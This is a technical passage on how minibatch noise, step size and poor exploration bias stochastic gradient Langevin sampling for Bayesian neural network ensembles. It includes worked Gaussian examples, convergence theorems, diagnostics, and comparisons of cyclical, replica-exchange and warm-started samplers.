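A model with one parameter is enough to show the size of each error. Suppose n = 100 observations come from a Gaussian with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and the prior on θ is flat. The posterior is then a Gaussian centred on the sample mean ȳ, with variance 1/n = 0.01. A minibatch with mean ȳ_B estimates the gradient of the log posterior as n(ȳ_B − θ). Put that into Welling and Teh's form of the update, write a = εn/2, and subtract ȳ from both sides:

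$$\theta_{t+1}-\bar y = (1-a)(\theta_t-\bar y) + a(\bar y_B-\bar y) + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\xi_t.$$

The three terms on the right are independent, so their variances add. In the long run the variance v is the same before and after a step, which gives an equation for it:

$$v = (1-a)^2 v + a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_B) + \varepsilon, \qquad\text{so}\qquad v = \frac{\varepsilon + a^2\,\mathrm{Var}(\bar y_B)}{a(2-a)}.$$

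If ε = 0.004, then a = 0.2 and the denominator is 0.36. With full gradients, ȳ_B equals ȳ, so the variance of ȳ_B is zero and v = 0.004/0.36 = 0.0111. This equals 1/(100 × 0.9), which is 11% more than the posterior variance of 1/100.

If each batch has 10 observations, drawn with replacement from data with variance 1, the batch mean has variance 0.1 and the gradient estimate has variance 100² × 0.1 = 1,000. The update multiplies the gradient by ε/2 = 0.002, which adds 0.002² × 1,000 = 0.004 to the variance at every step. The injected noise adds the same amount, so Welling and Teh's ratio α is 1. The chain's variance is 0.008/0.36 = 0.0222, or 2.2 times the true variance.

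For any step and batch size, the formula becomes

$$v = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{1+\alpha}{1-\varepsilon n/4}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon n}{4}\cdot\frac{n}{b}.$$

The minibatch error α is n/b times as large as the step-size error εn/4. That ratio is 10 here and would be 500 for 50,000 examples in batches of 100. In *Quantifying the mini-batching error in Bayesian inference for Adaptive Langevin dynamics*, Sekkat and Stoltz (2021) derive the corresponding result for smooth posteriors in general. They conclude that the minibatch error is usually orders of magnitude larger than the step-size error, unless the batch is a sizeable fraction of the data.

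Vollmer, Zygalakis and Teh solved a version of this model with a Gaussian prior in *Exploration of the (Non-)asymptotic Bias and Variance of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*. They point out that the chain's mean is correct at every step size, so only the spread is wrong. This error may have little effect on predictions. The SGLD chain gives θ more than twice its posterior variance, but the predictive variance of a new observation rises only from 1.01 to 1.022.

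The same recursion also gives the other two errors. The distance between the chain's mean and the posterior mean is multiplied by 0.8 at each step, so a chain that starts ten posterior standard deviations away is, on average, about 0.1 standard deviations away after 20 steps. Successive draws have a correlation of 0.8, and averaging K of them is as precise as averaging K/9 independent draws, because (1 + 0.8)/(1 − 0.8) = 9. Cutting ε to 0.0004 reduces the variance of the minibatch chain to 0.0111, but burn-in then takes about 220 steps and matching one independent draw takes 99.

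For a fixed number of steps, a smaller step size lowers the bias but increases the fluctuations. For K steps of size ε, Vollmer and colleagues bound the mean squared error by a constant times ε² + 1/(Kε). The best constant step size is of order K^(−1/3), which gives a mean squared error of order K^(−2/3). Halving the root-mean-square error therefore takes eight times as many steps, whereas with independent draws it would take four times as many. Shrinking the step size during the run reduces the error by at most a constant factor.

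When steps are short, minibatch noise has little effect on how much averages over the samples fluctuate. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Gradient Generalized Non-reversible Langevin Monte Carlo Algorithms* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies averages of bounded smooth functions, such as a predicted probability, over 1/h² steps of size h. As h shrinks, the error of the average becomes Gaussian with a standard deviation proportional to √h, and the constant of proportionality is the same for minibatch and full gradients. The theorem applies where α is already small, because the variance of the gradient noise stays fixed as h shrinks.

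### Constant steps on large data sets

Most users keep η, the step size for the mean loss, constant as the data set grows. In the Gaussian model η equals a. If η stays at 0.2 with batches of 10 and n rises to one million, the posterior variance falls to 0.000001, but the chain's variance stays at 0.0111, so its standard deviation is about 105 times too large. The injected noise now accounts for one part in 10,000 of the chain's variance. Removing that noise, which turns SGLD into plain stochastic gradient descent, would leave the samples practically unchanged, and so would lowering the temperature.

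*The promises and pitfalls of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (Brosse, Moulines and Durmus, 2018) compares the long-run distributions of SGLD and plain stochastic gradient descent for smooth, convex losses whose total curvature grows in proportion to the number of data points, n. It measures the difference by the Wasserstein distance W₂, the smallest root-mean-square distance over which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. The paper proves that the distance between the two distributions shrinks like 1/√n as n grows. In a one-parameter Bayesian linear regression, it also proves that the distance from SGLD to the posterior stays above a positive constant as n grows.

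Experiments on a two-parameter logistic regression with up to 100,000 simulated examples agree. The distance between the chain's average and the posterior's peak fell in proportion to 1/n with full gradients, but levelled off with SGLD and with plain gradient descent.

One remedy is to keep α fixed. If the batch size stays the same, ε then has to shrink like 1/n², or equivalently η like 1/n, and the chain needs correspondingly more steps. Brosse and colleagues analyse an alternative, the control-variate gradient with a reference point θ̂. In the Gaussian model, this removes the minibatch noise entirely. Each observation's gradient is yᵢ − θ, so its difference from the value at θ̂ is θ̂ − θ, the same for every observation. The chain's variance is 0.0111 even with batches of one.

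With other losses some noise remains, and it grows with the distance from θ̂. Brosse and colleagues proved that the control-variate chain, with η constant, still comes within a distance of order √(dη/n) of the posterior, where d is the number of weights, which is the same rate as the full-gradient chain. The posterior's width is of order √(d/n), so the relative error depends on η and more data doesn't remove it, just as the 11% excess in the Gaussian model is the same for every n. After an initial optimization that takes time proportional to n, the amount of data the chain must process to reach an accuracy of order 1/√n doesn't grow with n.

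These theorems assume a convex loss, so they don't cover neural networks. Near a minimum, though, the loss is roughly quadratic, so the Gaussian recursion applies approximately along each direction of the weights. When α is far above 1, the sampled networks therefore differ mainly because of minibatch noise, and the ensemble resembles snapshots from ordinary training at a constant learning rate.

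### How the bias depends on the step

Sekkat and Stoltz's analysis, like that of Vollmer and colleagues, gives a bias proportional to the step for averages of smooth functions. A bound on the Wasserstein distance is more demanding because it limits the error for all functions of bounded slope at once. Paulin and Whalley (2026), in *Theoretical guarantees for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, proved such a bound in October 2026. Let h = ε/2, and suppose the curvature of the negative log posterior lies between μ > 0 and L in every direction. Let σ₂² be the average squared length of the minibatch gradient's error, and σ₄⁴ the average fourth power of that length, both over the posterior. If the error is zero on average and changes with θ at a bounded rate, then for small enough h the chain's long-run distribution π_h satisfies

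$$W_2(\pi_h, \pi) \;\le\; \frac{12\,hL\sqrt{d} + N_h}{\sqrt{\mu}}.$$

π is the posterior, and N_h, the contribution of the minibatch noise, is the smaller of hσ₄²/2 and σ₂√(2h). The bias is of order h if the fourth moment is finite, and of order √h if only the variance is finite.

The proof runs an SGLD chain next to a full-gradient chain and tracks the distance between them. The standard argument gives both chains identical Gaussian noise, so the whole gradient error counts as displacement, with a mean square of h²σ₂² per step. This overestimates the effect of the error, because adding a small error to much larger Gaussian noise barely changes the distribution of the noise. Paulin and Whalley pair the noise of the two chains optimally, which reduces the squared displacement to at most h³σ₄⁴/8 per step. Curvature shrinks earlier displacements at a rate of about μh per step, so the accumulated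 squared distance is about the squared displacement of one step divided by μh, which is of order h² instead of h.

In the Gaussian example, h = 0.002 and μ = L = 100. If the minibatch noise is Gaussian, σ₄² is about 1,732 and the bound on W₂ is 0.41. The true distance is the difference between the two standard deviations, 0.149 − 0.100 = 0.049, so the bound is about eight times the true distance. The bound is useful for finding the rate at which the bias falls, but much less useful for estimating the bias at a particular step size.

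The fourth moment matters when gradient errors are rare and very large. Paulin and Whalley consider an error that equals ±σ/√p with total probability p and is otherwise zero. Its variance is σ² for every p, but as p shrinks, the Gaussian noise no longer masks the spikes. For p = 10⁻⁸ and σ = 2, they computed a bias that scales as √h over a range of step sizes h, and as h only at smaller ones. If such spikes affect every weight and h = 1/√d, the worst-case distance grows with the dimension d like d^(1/4), whereas it stays bounded for Gaussian errors of the same variance.

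This is a reason to check the largest minibatch gradients in a run as well as the gradient variance. Another option is a sampler in which a single large gradient can't move the weights far. *Robust Stochastic Gradient Posterior Sampling with Lattice Based Discretisation* (Mensch, Holdijk and colleagues, 2026) uses one in which each weight moves by fixed increments and the gradient changes only the odds of moving up or down. In Bayesian regression and classification, this sampler stayed stable under heavy-tailed gradient noise and at batch sizes where SGLD failed.

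### What a given accuracy takes

Small batches make each step cheap but require shorter steps. Majka, Nagapetyan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics*, worked out in September 2026 which effect wins. They count the training examples that a method processes to estimate the posterior average of one function with a root-mean-square error of at most q. They assume that the function has bounded slope, that every single example's loss is smooth and strongly convex, and that the derivatives of the gradient are bounded. Up to constants, the counts are

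$$\text{full gradients:}\quad \max\left(\frac{1}{nq^2},1\right)\ln\frac1q\cdot\frac{1}{q}\cdot n,$$

$$\text{SGLD:}\quad \max\left(\frac{1}{nq^2},1\right)\ln\frac1q\cdot\max\left(\frac1q,\;\frac{1}{q^2}\left(\frac1b-\frac1n\right)\right)\cdot b.$$

The factors are, in order, the number of independent chains, the diffusion time per chain, the number of steps per unit of time, and the number of examples per step. One chain is enough once n exceeds 1/q², because the posterior is then narrower than q.

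For batches much smaller than the data set, SGLD is cheaper when n is above about 1/q. Full gradients win only when n < 1/q and b/n < 1 − qn. Majka and colleagues tested this on a Gaussian-mean model with q = 0.001, which puts the crossover near n = 1,000. With batches of 20, they counted these numbers of processed examples when estimating the average of sin θ:

| n | Full gradients | SGLD |
|---|---|---|
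| 100 | 57 million | 240 million |
| 1,000 | 56 million | 36 million |
| 100,000 | 90 million | 0.7 million |
| 10 million | 6.9 billion | 0.4 million |

Nagapetyan and colleagues concluded in 2017 that the total hardly depends on the batch size. Majka and colleagues, including Nagapetyan, now attribute that conclusion to loose bounds. But the new advantage depends on q being an absolute error. At n = 10 million, the posterior standard deviation in their test model is about 0.00004, so an estimate can be off by 26 posterior standard deviations and still meet the target, an accuracy that an optimizer could also reach.

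In the Gaussian example, SGLD with small batches processes as much data as the full-gradient chain to get the posterior's spread right to within a given percentage. With batches of 10 and ε = 0.0004, SGLD has a variance of 0.0111, the same as the full-gradient chain at ε = 0.004. It needs ten times as many steps to cover the same diffusion time, but uses a tenth of the data per step. This comparison is more relevant for an ensemble, whose benefit comes from the spread of its members, and it means that small batches alone save little data. Control variates do save data, because they allow a long step with a small batch.

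### Making room for the minibatch noise

A sampler can also inject less noise to compensate for what the minibatches add. In the Gaussian example, the minibatch noise happens to have exactly the variance that the injected noise should have, so minibatch gradient descent with no injected noise would have a variance of 0.0111, as good as full gradients. This match depends on the step size and batch size. Vollmer and colleagues propose a more general correction, which multiplies the injected noise by 1 − α/2 and here lowers the variance from 0.0222 to 0.0139. In this model, the correction is worse than none once α exceeds 4. It also requires the covariance matrix of the gradient noise, which has 10¹² entries for a million weights.

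Adaptive Langevin dynamics avoids estimating that matrix. It gives the weights velocities, as SGHMC does, but adjusts the friction automatically. When extra noise makes the velocities too large on average, the friction rises and brings them back to the correct level. Sekkat and Stoltz show that this removes the minibatch bias completely if the covariance of the gradient noise is the same everywhere, as it is for a Gaussian posterior. In a model with a mixture of two Gaussians, the covariance varied a lot over the sampled region, but the method still reduced the bias substantially. The remaining bias was proportional to how far the covariance strayed from its average.

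*Controlled Langevin Dynamics for Sampling of Feedforward Neural Networks Trained with Minibatches* (Zambon, Caruso and colleagues, March 2026) describes a version of Langevin dynamics for neural networks called pseudo-Langevin dynamics. Each weight i has a velocity and a fictitious mass Mᵢ. Langevin dynamics with friction γ and time step δt needs noise of variance (1 − c²)Mᵢ/β in each half-step, where c = e^(−γδt/2). A minibatch gradient with variance Vᵢ already contributes (δt/2)²Vᵢ of this variance. The algorithm estimates Vᵢ from repeated minibatches and adds only enough noise to supply the rest.

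This ignores correlations between the gradient errors of different weights, but heavy enough masses make that safe, because they raise the total noise while leaving the minibatch part unchanged. The masses don't affect the long-run distribution of the weights, so the user may choose them freely. Zambon and colleagues set them so that minibatch noise makes up a small share of the total for every weight, 3% in their validation runs. They re-estimate the variances periodically and raise the mass of any weight whose share has grown too large. The friction has to be low enough for the finite step to follow the continuous dynamics closely, but lower friction also reduces the total noise. Heavier masses can compensate, but they make the weights move more slowly.

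They tested the method against hybrid (Hamiltonian) Monte Carlo, which is exact in the long run. They used an artificial ten-class problem and a network with 11,160 weights, with five training examples per weight. At each of several temperatures they compared the average loss, the squared length of the weight vector and the training error. The two methods' results differed by about 2%, and slightly more at low temperatures, where both could get stuck in local minima. This is good evidence that the noise accounting works, but three averages over the whole network can agree while individual predictions differ. The comparison also began from trained networks, so it doesn't test whether the method can move between distant regions.

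In a speed comparison across three network sizes, Hybrid Monte Carlo was faster on the smaller ones, where a graphics card computes the full gradient quickly. At one million weights, Hybrid Monte Carlo barely moved from its starting point, while the pseudo-Langevin chain reached its equilibrium distance. At that size, no exact sampler is available to check the samples against, so practitioners have to rely on indirect checks.

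### Checks a practitioner can run

Rerunning the chain with half the step size and comparing the results can reveal bias from the step size. In the Gaussian example, going from ε = 0.004 to 0.002 lowers the variance from 0.0222 to 0.0158, a clear sign of bias. Because the bias is roughly proportional to the step, the two runs together also give a better estimate than either alone: 2 × 0.0158 − 0.0222 = 0.0094, close to the true 0.01. Majka and colleagues automate the check by running 1,000 pairs of chains, one with step h and one with h/2, and halving h until the mean squared difference falls below a tolerance.

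Comparing runs at two step sizes can detect bias only in a quantity that the bias affects. The mean of θ is correct at every step size, so the runs would agree on it even at α = 1. The comparison also needs enough samples to distinguish a change from chance. Estimating a variance to within 10% takes about 200 independent draws. Even then, the comparison misses errors that don't shrink with the step size, such as those from the drift term that pSGLD omits or from a region that neither run visits.

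**R̂ ("R-hat") is computed from several chains.** It compares the variance of a quantity over all chains pooled with its average variance inside each chain. The ratio is close to 1 if the chains cover the same distribution, and it rises if each chain is stuck in its own region, because pooling then adds variance. A common threshold is 1.1.

For neural network ensembles, R̂ on test-set predictions is the relevant measure, since the ensemble uses only predictions. Two chains may sit in regions of weight space that differ only by a swap of hidden units, in which case their weights disagree but their predictions are identical. Izmailov and colleagues found R̂ below 1.1 for 91% of the predicted probabilities on an image task, although some individual weights had very large R̂ values.

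An R̂ of 1 shows only that the chains agree with each other. Ten SGLD chains in the Gaussian example would all settle at a variance of 0.0222 and have an R̂ of 1. Ten chains that start from the same trained network can also agree because none has left its neighbourhood. Starting points should therefore come from separate random initializations.

Sommer, Wimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran up to 12 chains per problem on small regression networks and compared each chain with a linear model. Many chains in networks with ReLU activations got stuck near their starting points almost immediately. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with fixed settings produced a chain better than the linear model in only 1% of experiments, while a self-tuning variant did far better. Ensembles of the successful chains from networks with tanh activations had lower error than deep ensembles on all six data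 sets. This comparison measures only prediction, and once a user discards chains for predicting badly, the remaining chains are no longer a plain sample from the posterior.

One can compute the **effective sample size**, which is the equivalent number of independent draws (K/9 in the Gaussian example). *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) describes the version in Stan, a widely used program for Bayesian statistics. This version accounts for both the correlation within chains and the variation between them.

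A single chain can have a large effective sample size and still have missed most of the posterior. *Quasi-Reliable Estimates of Effective Sample Size* (2017) gives an example with a network of one hidden unit and four weights, fitted to 100 data points. About 100 saved points were enough by the effective sample size of one prediction, but by then the chain had explored only one peak, and its prediction was inaccurate.

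The effective sample size also doesn't measure bias. In the Gaussian example it is K/9 with either full gradients or batches of 10, although the minibatch chain's variance is twice as large. Cutting the step size tenfold removes most of that bias but lowers the effective sample size to K/99. Tuning SGLD for the most effective samples per step therefore leads to the step sizes at which the samples are furthest from the posterior.

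## Drawing ensemble members from several regions of weight space

A chain with the right noise and a good step size can still produce a poor ensemble if it stays in one low-loss region for the whole run. A neural network's posterior has many such regions, and networks from different regions can compute different functions. A Langevin chain rarely crosses the higher-loss areas between them.

In one dimension, Kramers' formula gives the average crossing time. Suppose f, the training error plus the prior term, has two minima, and the barrier between them rises Δ above the minimum where the chain starts. Let k₀ be the curvature at that minimum and k₁ the size of the curvature at the top of the barrier. The diffusion then crosses after a time of about

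$$\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{k_0 k_1}}\;e^{\beta\Delta}.$$

With β = 50,000, curvatures of 1 and η = 0.01, a barrier of 0.0001 takes about 93,000 steps to cross, and a barrier of 0.001 takes about 3 × 10²⁴. A real network has many dimensions, so a wide pass between two regions can shorten the crossing time, and minibatch noise also helps. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Cyclical Stochastic Gradient MCMC for Bayesian Deep Learning*, point out that the step size scales both the gradient update and the injected noise, so the small steps that keep the bias low also make the chain slow to leave its current region.

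Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Expanded Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, measured the effect on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. They started SGHMC, the sampler with momentum, from a checkpoint of Izmailov and colleagues' accurate Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) run, and compared ten networks from each method. The distance between successive HMC networks was 1.37 times the length of a weight vector, close to the roughly 1.41 expected for independent vectors of equal length. For SGHMC it was only 0.26 times. The individual SGHMC networks were better, with an average log loss of 0.69 against 0.80 for HMC, but their ensemble was worse, at 0.46 against 0.38.

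### Thinning one chain

The simplest remedy is to run one chain for longer and thin it. This takes one training run plus the extra sampling steps, but it can't provide ensemble members from regions the chain never reached.

Zhang and Ou reduced storage and the computation per prediction by pruning each sampled network, which means deleting its smallest weights, and then retraining the rest. Four of their language models, which together had 30% as many weights as one large unpruned model, lowered the perplexity (the exponential of the log loss per word) from 78.4 to 62.1. Part of that gain came from sharing weights between the models' input and output layers. Retraining improved the ensemble even without pruning, but it pushes each network towards a peak of the posterior, so the retrained networks are no longer posterior draws.

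Sommer and Rügamer argue against routine thinning. Because disk space is cheap, they would save most or all of the samples and compress the collection afterwards. This is practical for small networks, but each sample of an image network with 11.2 million weights takes 45 megabytes. Saving every step of eight 10,000-step chains would take 3.6 terabytes, compared with 36 gigabytes for every hundredth step.

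### A step size that rises and falls

Zhang and colleagues' cyclical schedule lets a single chain leave its region on purpose. Let h = ε/2, half of Welling and Teh's step size. Split K steps into M cycles of L = ⌈K/M⌉ steps each. At step k the step size is

$$h_k = \frac{h_0}{2}\left[\cos\left(\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{mod}(k-1,\,L)}{L}\right)+1\right].$$

It starts each cycle at h₀, falls almost to zero, and then jumps back to h₀. Each cycle has two phases:

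1. **Exploration.** For the first part of the cycle, the program leaves out the injected noise and runs plain minibatch gradient descent. The large steps carry the weights out of the old region, and the descent takes them into a low-loss region, which may be a new one.
2. **Sampling.** For the rest of the cycle, the program adds the noise for temperature 1 and saves networks.

A run of 100,000 steps with four cycles has 25,000 steps per cycle. The step size is 0.85h₀ after a quarter of the cycle, 0.5h₀ after half and 0.15h₀ after three quarters. In a test on a mixture of 25 Gaussians, Zhang and colleagues used the first quarter of each cycle for exploration, so the chain began saving samples at 85% of its largest step size, where the step-size bias is still large. In the same test, ordinary SGLD chains of 50,000 steps stayed in the peaks near their starting points.

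The schedule needs only one training run and no extra memory, although each cycle must be long enough to reach low loss again. Kim and colleagues caution that the schedule often needs many steps to move between peaks and still misses some.

For averages of smooth functions, Zhang and colleagues prove that the bias is of order 1/(h₀K) + h₀, but the proof leaves out the exploration phase. Their bound on the Wasserstein distance is much weaker, and with minibatch gradients no choice of h₀ takes it to zero. The terms for gradient noise grow with the total diffusion time h₀K, while too short a time leaves error from the starting point. The exploration phase also chooses regions the way an optimizer does, so how often it samples each region need not match that region's posterior probability.

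### Writing each weight matrix as a product

Kim and colleagues keep the cyclical schedule but replace each weight matrix W with a product PVQ, where P and Q are square, and run the sampler on the three factors. Because a change in one factor is multiplied by the other two, a step on the factors acts on W like a preconditioned step. After sampling, the user multiplies the factors into a single matrix, so prediction takes no longer than before.

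They prove an upper bound on the average distance between successive SGLD networks that grows with the number of factors. A larger upper bound allows longer moves but doesn't show that they happen, so the case rests on experiments, and those use SGHMC. On CIFAR-10, with a network of 274,042 weights and no data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images), the results were:

| Sampler | Test error | Log loss |
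|---|---|---|
| SGLD | 15.2% | 0.477 |
| SGHMC | 13.3% | 0.422 |
| SGHMC on the factors | 12.1% | 0.388 |

The expansion added 40% more parameters during sampling, but only about 5% more time.

Started from the HMC checkpoint, the expanded sampler moved 1.37 lengths between networks, as HMC does. Its ensemble had a log loss of 0.35, better than HMC's 0.38. This lower loss suggests that it was sampling a different distribution from HMC. A Gaussian prior on P, V and Q is not a Gaussian prior on their product. Kim and colleagues' reported distances also imply weight vectors about four times as long as HMC's. The method looks useful for prediction, but this comparison doesn't show that it follows the original posterior more closely. Kim and colleagues concede that deep ensembles usually beat stochastic gradient samplers when training time is not a concern.

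### Swapping between hot and cold chains

Replica exchange, also called parallel tempering, runs a cold chain at temperature T₁ and a hot chain at a higher temperature T₂, where barriers hold the weights back less. At intervals the two chains may swap positions, which can put the cold chain in a region that the hot chain found. Let U(θ) be the negative log of prior times likelihood, so that each chain targets e^(−U/T). Chains at θ₁ (cold) and θ₂ (hot) swap with probability min(1, S), where

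$$S = \exp\left[\delta\,\big(U(\theta_1)-U(\theta_2)\big)\right], \qquad \delta = \frac{1}{T_1}-\frac{1}{T_2}.$$

S is the joint density of the two positions after the swap divided by their joint density before it. If the hot chain is at a lower U than the cold chain, the swap always happens. Otherwise it happens with probability S, which leaves both long-run distributions unchanged.

Computing U takes a full pass through the data. Deng, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *Non-convex Learning via Replica Exchange Stochastic Gradient MCMC*, estimate it from a minibatch instead, and this distorts the rule. Suppose each estimate Ũ has a Gaussian error with variance σ². The difference between two estimates then has variance 2σ², and putting it into the exponential gives S times e^(δ²σ²) on average. In their first test, with δ = 0.9 and σ = 2, the swap factor would be about 26 times too large. The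 corrected factor is

$$\hat S = \exp\left[\delta\left(\tilde U(\theta_1)-\tilde U(\theta_2)-\delta\sigma^2\right)\right].$$

On a mixture of two Gaussians, plain SGLD took a very long time to leave its first peak. Uncorrected swaps spread the samples quickly but converged to the wrong proportions, while corrected swaps came close to the true distribution.

The correction becomes much larger than the loss for image networks. If the losses of single examples have a standard deviation of 0.1, a batch of 256 from 50,000 examples gives σ ≈ 312. At the temperatures Deng and colleagues used, 0.01 and 0.05, δ is 80 and the correction δσ² is 7.8 million. The summed training loss is 1,000 if the average is 0.02 per example. Deng and colleagues measured corrections thousands of times larger than the losses and concluded that an exact correction would prevent all swaps.

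They therefore divide the correction by a factor F, which makes swaps more frequent but less accurate. The best starting value of F on CIFAR-10 and its 100-class version, CIFAR-100, was 300,000, which removes nearly all of the correction. With it, a small network's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 72.5% to 74.1%, and a large network's rose from 83.8% to 84.4%. The gains on CIFAR-10 were 0.1 to 0.4 percentage points. These runs used SGHMC, not SGLD, and lowered the temperatures during training. The results show that occasional swaps help an optimizer find better networks, but they are weak evidence about posterior sampling.

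Replica exchange takes one full run per temperature, and a user saves networks only from the cold chain. Estimating σ² added less than 5% to the computation. A program can exchange the two temperatures instead of copying millions of weights, since the result has the same distribution. With more than two temperatures, *Non-convex Bayesian Learning via Stochastic Gradient Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2023) applies the same kind of correction to swaps between neighbouring ones. (Contour sampling aims at similar jumps with a single chain, by flattening the barriers and reweighting the samples.)

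### Chains that start from separately trained networks

Most recent work gives up on crossing barriers and starts chains on different sides of them. This is the Bayesian deep ensemble:

1. Train M networks from different random initializations with an ordinary optimizer.
2. Start a sampling chain at each trained network and discard a short warm-up.
3. Save S networks from each chain.
4. Average the predicted probabilities of all M × S networks.

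This approach takes M training runs plus the sampling, but all the chains can run in parallel. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) uses about half as much computation for sampling as for the initial optimization, as a rule of thumb. Prediction becomes the bottleneck. Sommer and Rügamer estimate that sampled ensembles can take up to 1,000 times as much computation per prediction as one network, even when the work runs in parallel.

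Sommer, Diao and colleagues ran the most informative comparison, because it includes a version of SGLD. They trained eight image networks of 11.2 million weights each on CIFAR-10, then ran 5,000 warm-up steps and 10,000 sampling steps from each one. They saved the network at every hundredth sampling step, which gave ensembles of 800 networks. The cyclical SGLD chains ran four cycles each, with additional steps for exploration. The first row below shows results without sampling, so its last two columns describe a deep ensemble of eight networks.

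| Method | Accuracy, one start | Log loss, one start | Accuracy, eight starts | Log loss, eight starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained networks only | 85.4% | 0.439 | 90.0% | 0.303 |
| Cyclical SGLD | 88.4% | 0.365 | 91.4% | 0.258 |
| SGHMC | 87.2% | 0.387 | 91.0% | 0.291 |
| pSMILE | 88.6% | 0.355 | 91.4% | 0.260 |

Eight separate starts without any sampling cut the log loss by 0.136, while one cyclical SGLD chain cut it by 0.074. Using both cut it by 0.181, less than the sum of the two, so the gains partly overlap.

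The pSMILE row is the paper's own method, a stochastic microcanonical Langevin ensemble. Its sampler moves the weights at constant speed and uses the gradient only to change their direction. It injects no noise and relies on minibatch noise for randomness. Sommer, Diao and colleagues prove that, in the limit of small steps, the posterior remains the long-run distribution if the gradient noise is equally strong in every direction, but not otherwise. To even out the noise, pSMILE rescales each weight by a running estimate of its gradient noise. Like pSGLD, it is biased because it leaves out the drift term that a changing scale requires.

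On ten-dimensional test distributions with artificial noise, the rescaling reduced the bias well below SGLD's in most settings. On CIFAR-10, the log loss of the finished method, pSMILE, differed from that of cyclical SGLD by less than the variation between repeated runs. On a vision transformer with 22 million weights, using four chains and a ten-class image set, pSMILE had the lowest log loss, at 0.771 compared with 0.782 for cyclical SGLD and 0.986 for the deep ensemble. Accuracy hardly differed (77.3%, 76.4% and 76.9%). These results depend on the step size, as pSMILE's log loss was best at 0.15 but rose to 1.059 at 0.20, worse than with no sampling.

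All these networks are weak by ordinary standards. Deng and colleagues' smallest network, trained with plain momentum gradient descent, reached 94.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than any ensemble in the table. The training recipe probably explains most of the gap. When Kim and colleagues added data augmentation and lowered the posterior temperature to 0.01, their method's error fell from 12.1% to 6.9%, a larger change than any they got by switching samplers.

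*Guiding Posterior Exploration with Optimizer-Derived Geometry* (Schlager, Sommer and colleagues, July 2026) describes a way to shorten the warm-up. The optimizer AdamW already keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. The method uses these averages, or the last gradient, to set the scale of the sampler's steps, then holds the scale fixed, so no correction term is needed. In its most stable version, all the weights in a layer share one scale.

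Schlager and colleagues tested this with SGHMC on five tasks, with 4 to 10 chains and three random seeds per task. With the three scale estimates and no warm-up, the sampled ensembles improved on deep ensembles by 9% to 10% on average in scores that measure the quality of predicted probabilities. Warm-started SGHMC with no rescaling improved by 7%, so the scale estimates added about 2 to 3 points, though plain SGHMC was slightly better on the language task. A version that adapts its scales during a warm-up improved by 4%. They found that it overwrote the scales from training and made the chains' scales more alike, which they suggest is why it did worse.

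### How strong the case for sampling is

Sommer and Rügamer's position paper, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, uses four experiments to argue that sampling now equals or beats optimization at scale. None of the experiments uses plain SGLD. Two are the pSMILE results above, which the paper compares only with deep ensembles, leaving out the tie with cyclical SGLD. In the third, a sampler called SMS-UBU achieved a log loss of 0.31 on a 73-million-weight image network, compared with 0.56 for stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from one run into a single network.

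The fourth experiment sampled 218 million of the 8 billion weights of the language model Llama 3 with SGHMC. The score for detecting unfamiliar text (the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance) rose from 0.80 to 0.95, but the loss on English text worsened from 4.20 to 4.40. The last two comparisons were between many networks and one, so they don't show how much of the benefit came from posterior sampling and how much from averaging.

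Their airfoil experiment does compare ensembles, on a regression problem with 1,503 examples and a network with three hidden layers of 16 units. They ran each method on ten processor cores with three seeds. A deep ensemble needed 35 networks to match the predictive density of one warm-started chain with 1,000 samples, and it took longer to train. However, each prediction from the chain requires evaluating 1,000 networks instead of 35.

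This result comes from full-batch sampling and doesn't carry over to every minibatch sampler. Sommer, Diao and colleagues used the same data set and network size, with ten warm-started chains per method. Their full-batch microcanonical ensemble reached a log predictive density of 0.67 per test point (higher is better). SGHMC reached −0.18 with the same number of steps and 0.18 with the same number of passes through the data. An early version of pSMILE reached 0.63 with equal passes. They did not report SGLD on this task, so the airfoil results are not direct evidence for SGLD ensembles.

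Supporters of the method acknowledge that warm-started chains explore only the neighbourhood of each trained network, which a critic can object to. Schlager and colleagues describe the chains as exploring local basins, and Sommer and Rügamer write that in high dimensions the sampling path stays localized. The optimizer and the random initializations therefore determine which regions the ensemble contains. Sommer and Rügamer reply that nobody can guarantee convergence for a large network with a realistic amount of computation. They say that sampling remains an approximation and should be judged by whether it predicts and measures uncertainty better than alternatives with more rigid assumptions. They think the remedy is more parallel chains, because exploration concerns them more than the accuracy of each step.

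That is a fair defence of the ensembles as predictors, since sampling around each trained network improved on the deep ensemble in the CIFAR-10 table. But it doesn't make the average a posterior average. Suppose one region holds 90% of the posterior probability and another holds 10%, and the optimizer reaches each in half of its runs. Even with perfect sampling inside both regions, averaging the runs equally gives each region half of the weight, and adding more chains doesn't correct this.

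## Weighted variants: step-size weights, importance weights and contour sampling

An equal-weight average over saved networks is right only if the chain saved networks in each part of weight space in proportion to the posterior probability there. When it didn't, giving each saved network θₛ its own weight wₛ can sometimes repair the average:

$$\hat p(y\mid x) = \frac{\sum_s w_s\, p(y\mid x,\theta_s)}{\sum_s w_s}.$$

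There are three reasons to weight the sampled networks. If the step size changed during the run, some networks represent more of the chain's time than others, and weights account for this. If the chain sampled an altered distribution that is easier to explore, weights convert the result back to the posterior. A user can also fit the weights on held-out data to improve prediction.

### Weighting by step size

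In Welling and Teh's convention, a step of size ε advances the Langevin diffusion by a time ε. The diffusion visits each region for a share of time equal to its posterior probability, so a network from which the chain took a long step should count for more than one from which it took a short step. Teh, Thiery and Vollmer (2014), in *Consistency and fluctuations for stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics*, therefore estimate the posterior average of a function φ, such as a predicted probability, by

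$$\hat\varphi_K = \frac{1}{S_K}\sum_{t=1}^{K}\varepsilon_t\,\varphi(\theta_{t-1}), \qquad S_K = \sum_{t=1}^{K}\varepsilon_t.$$

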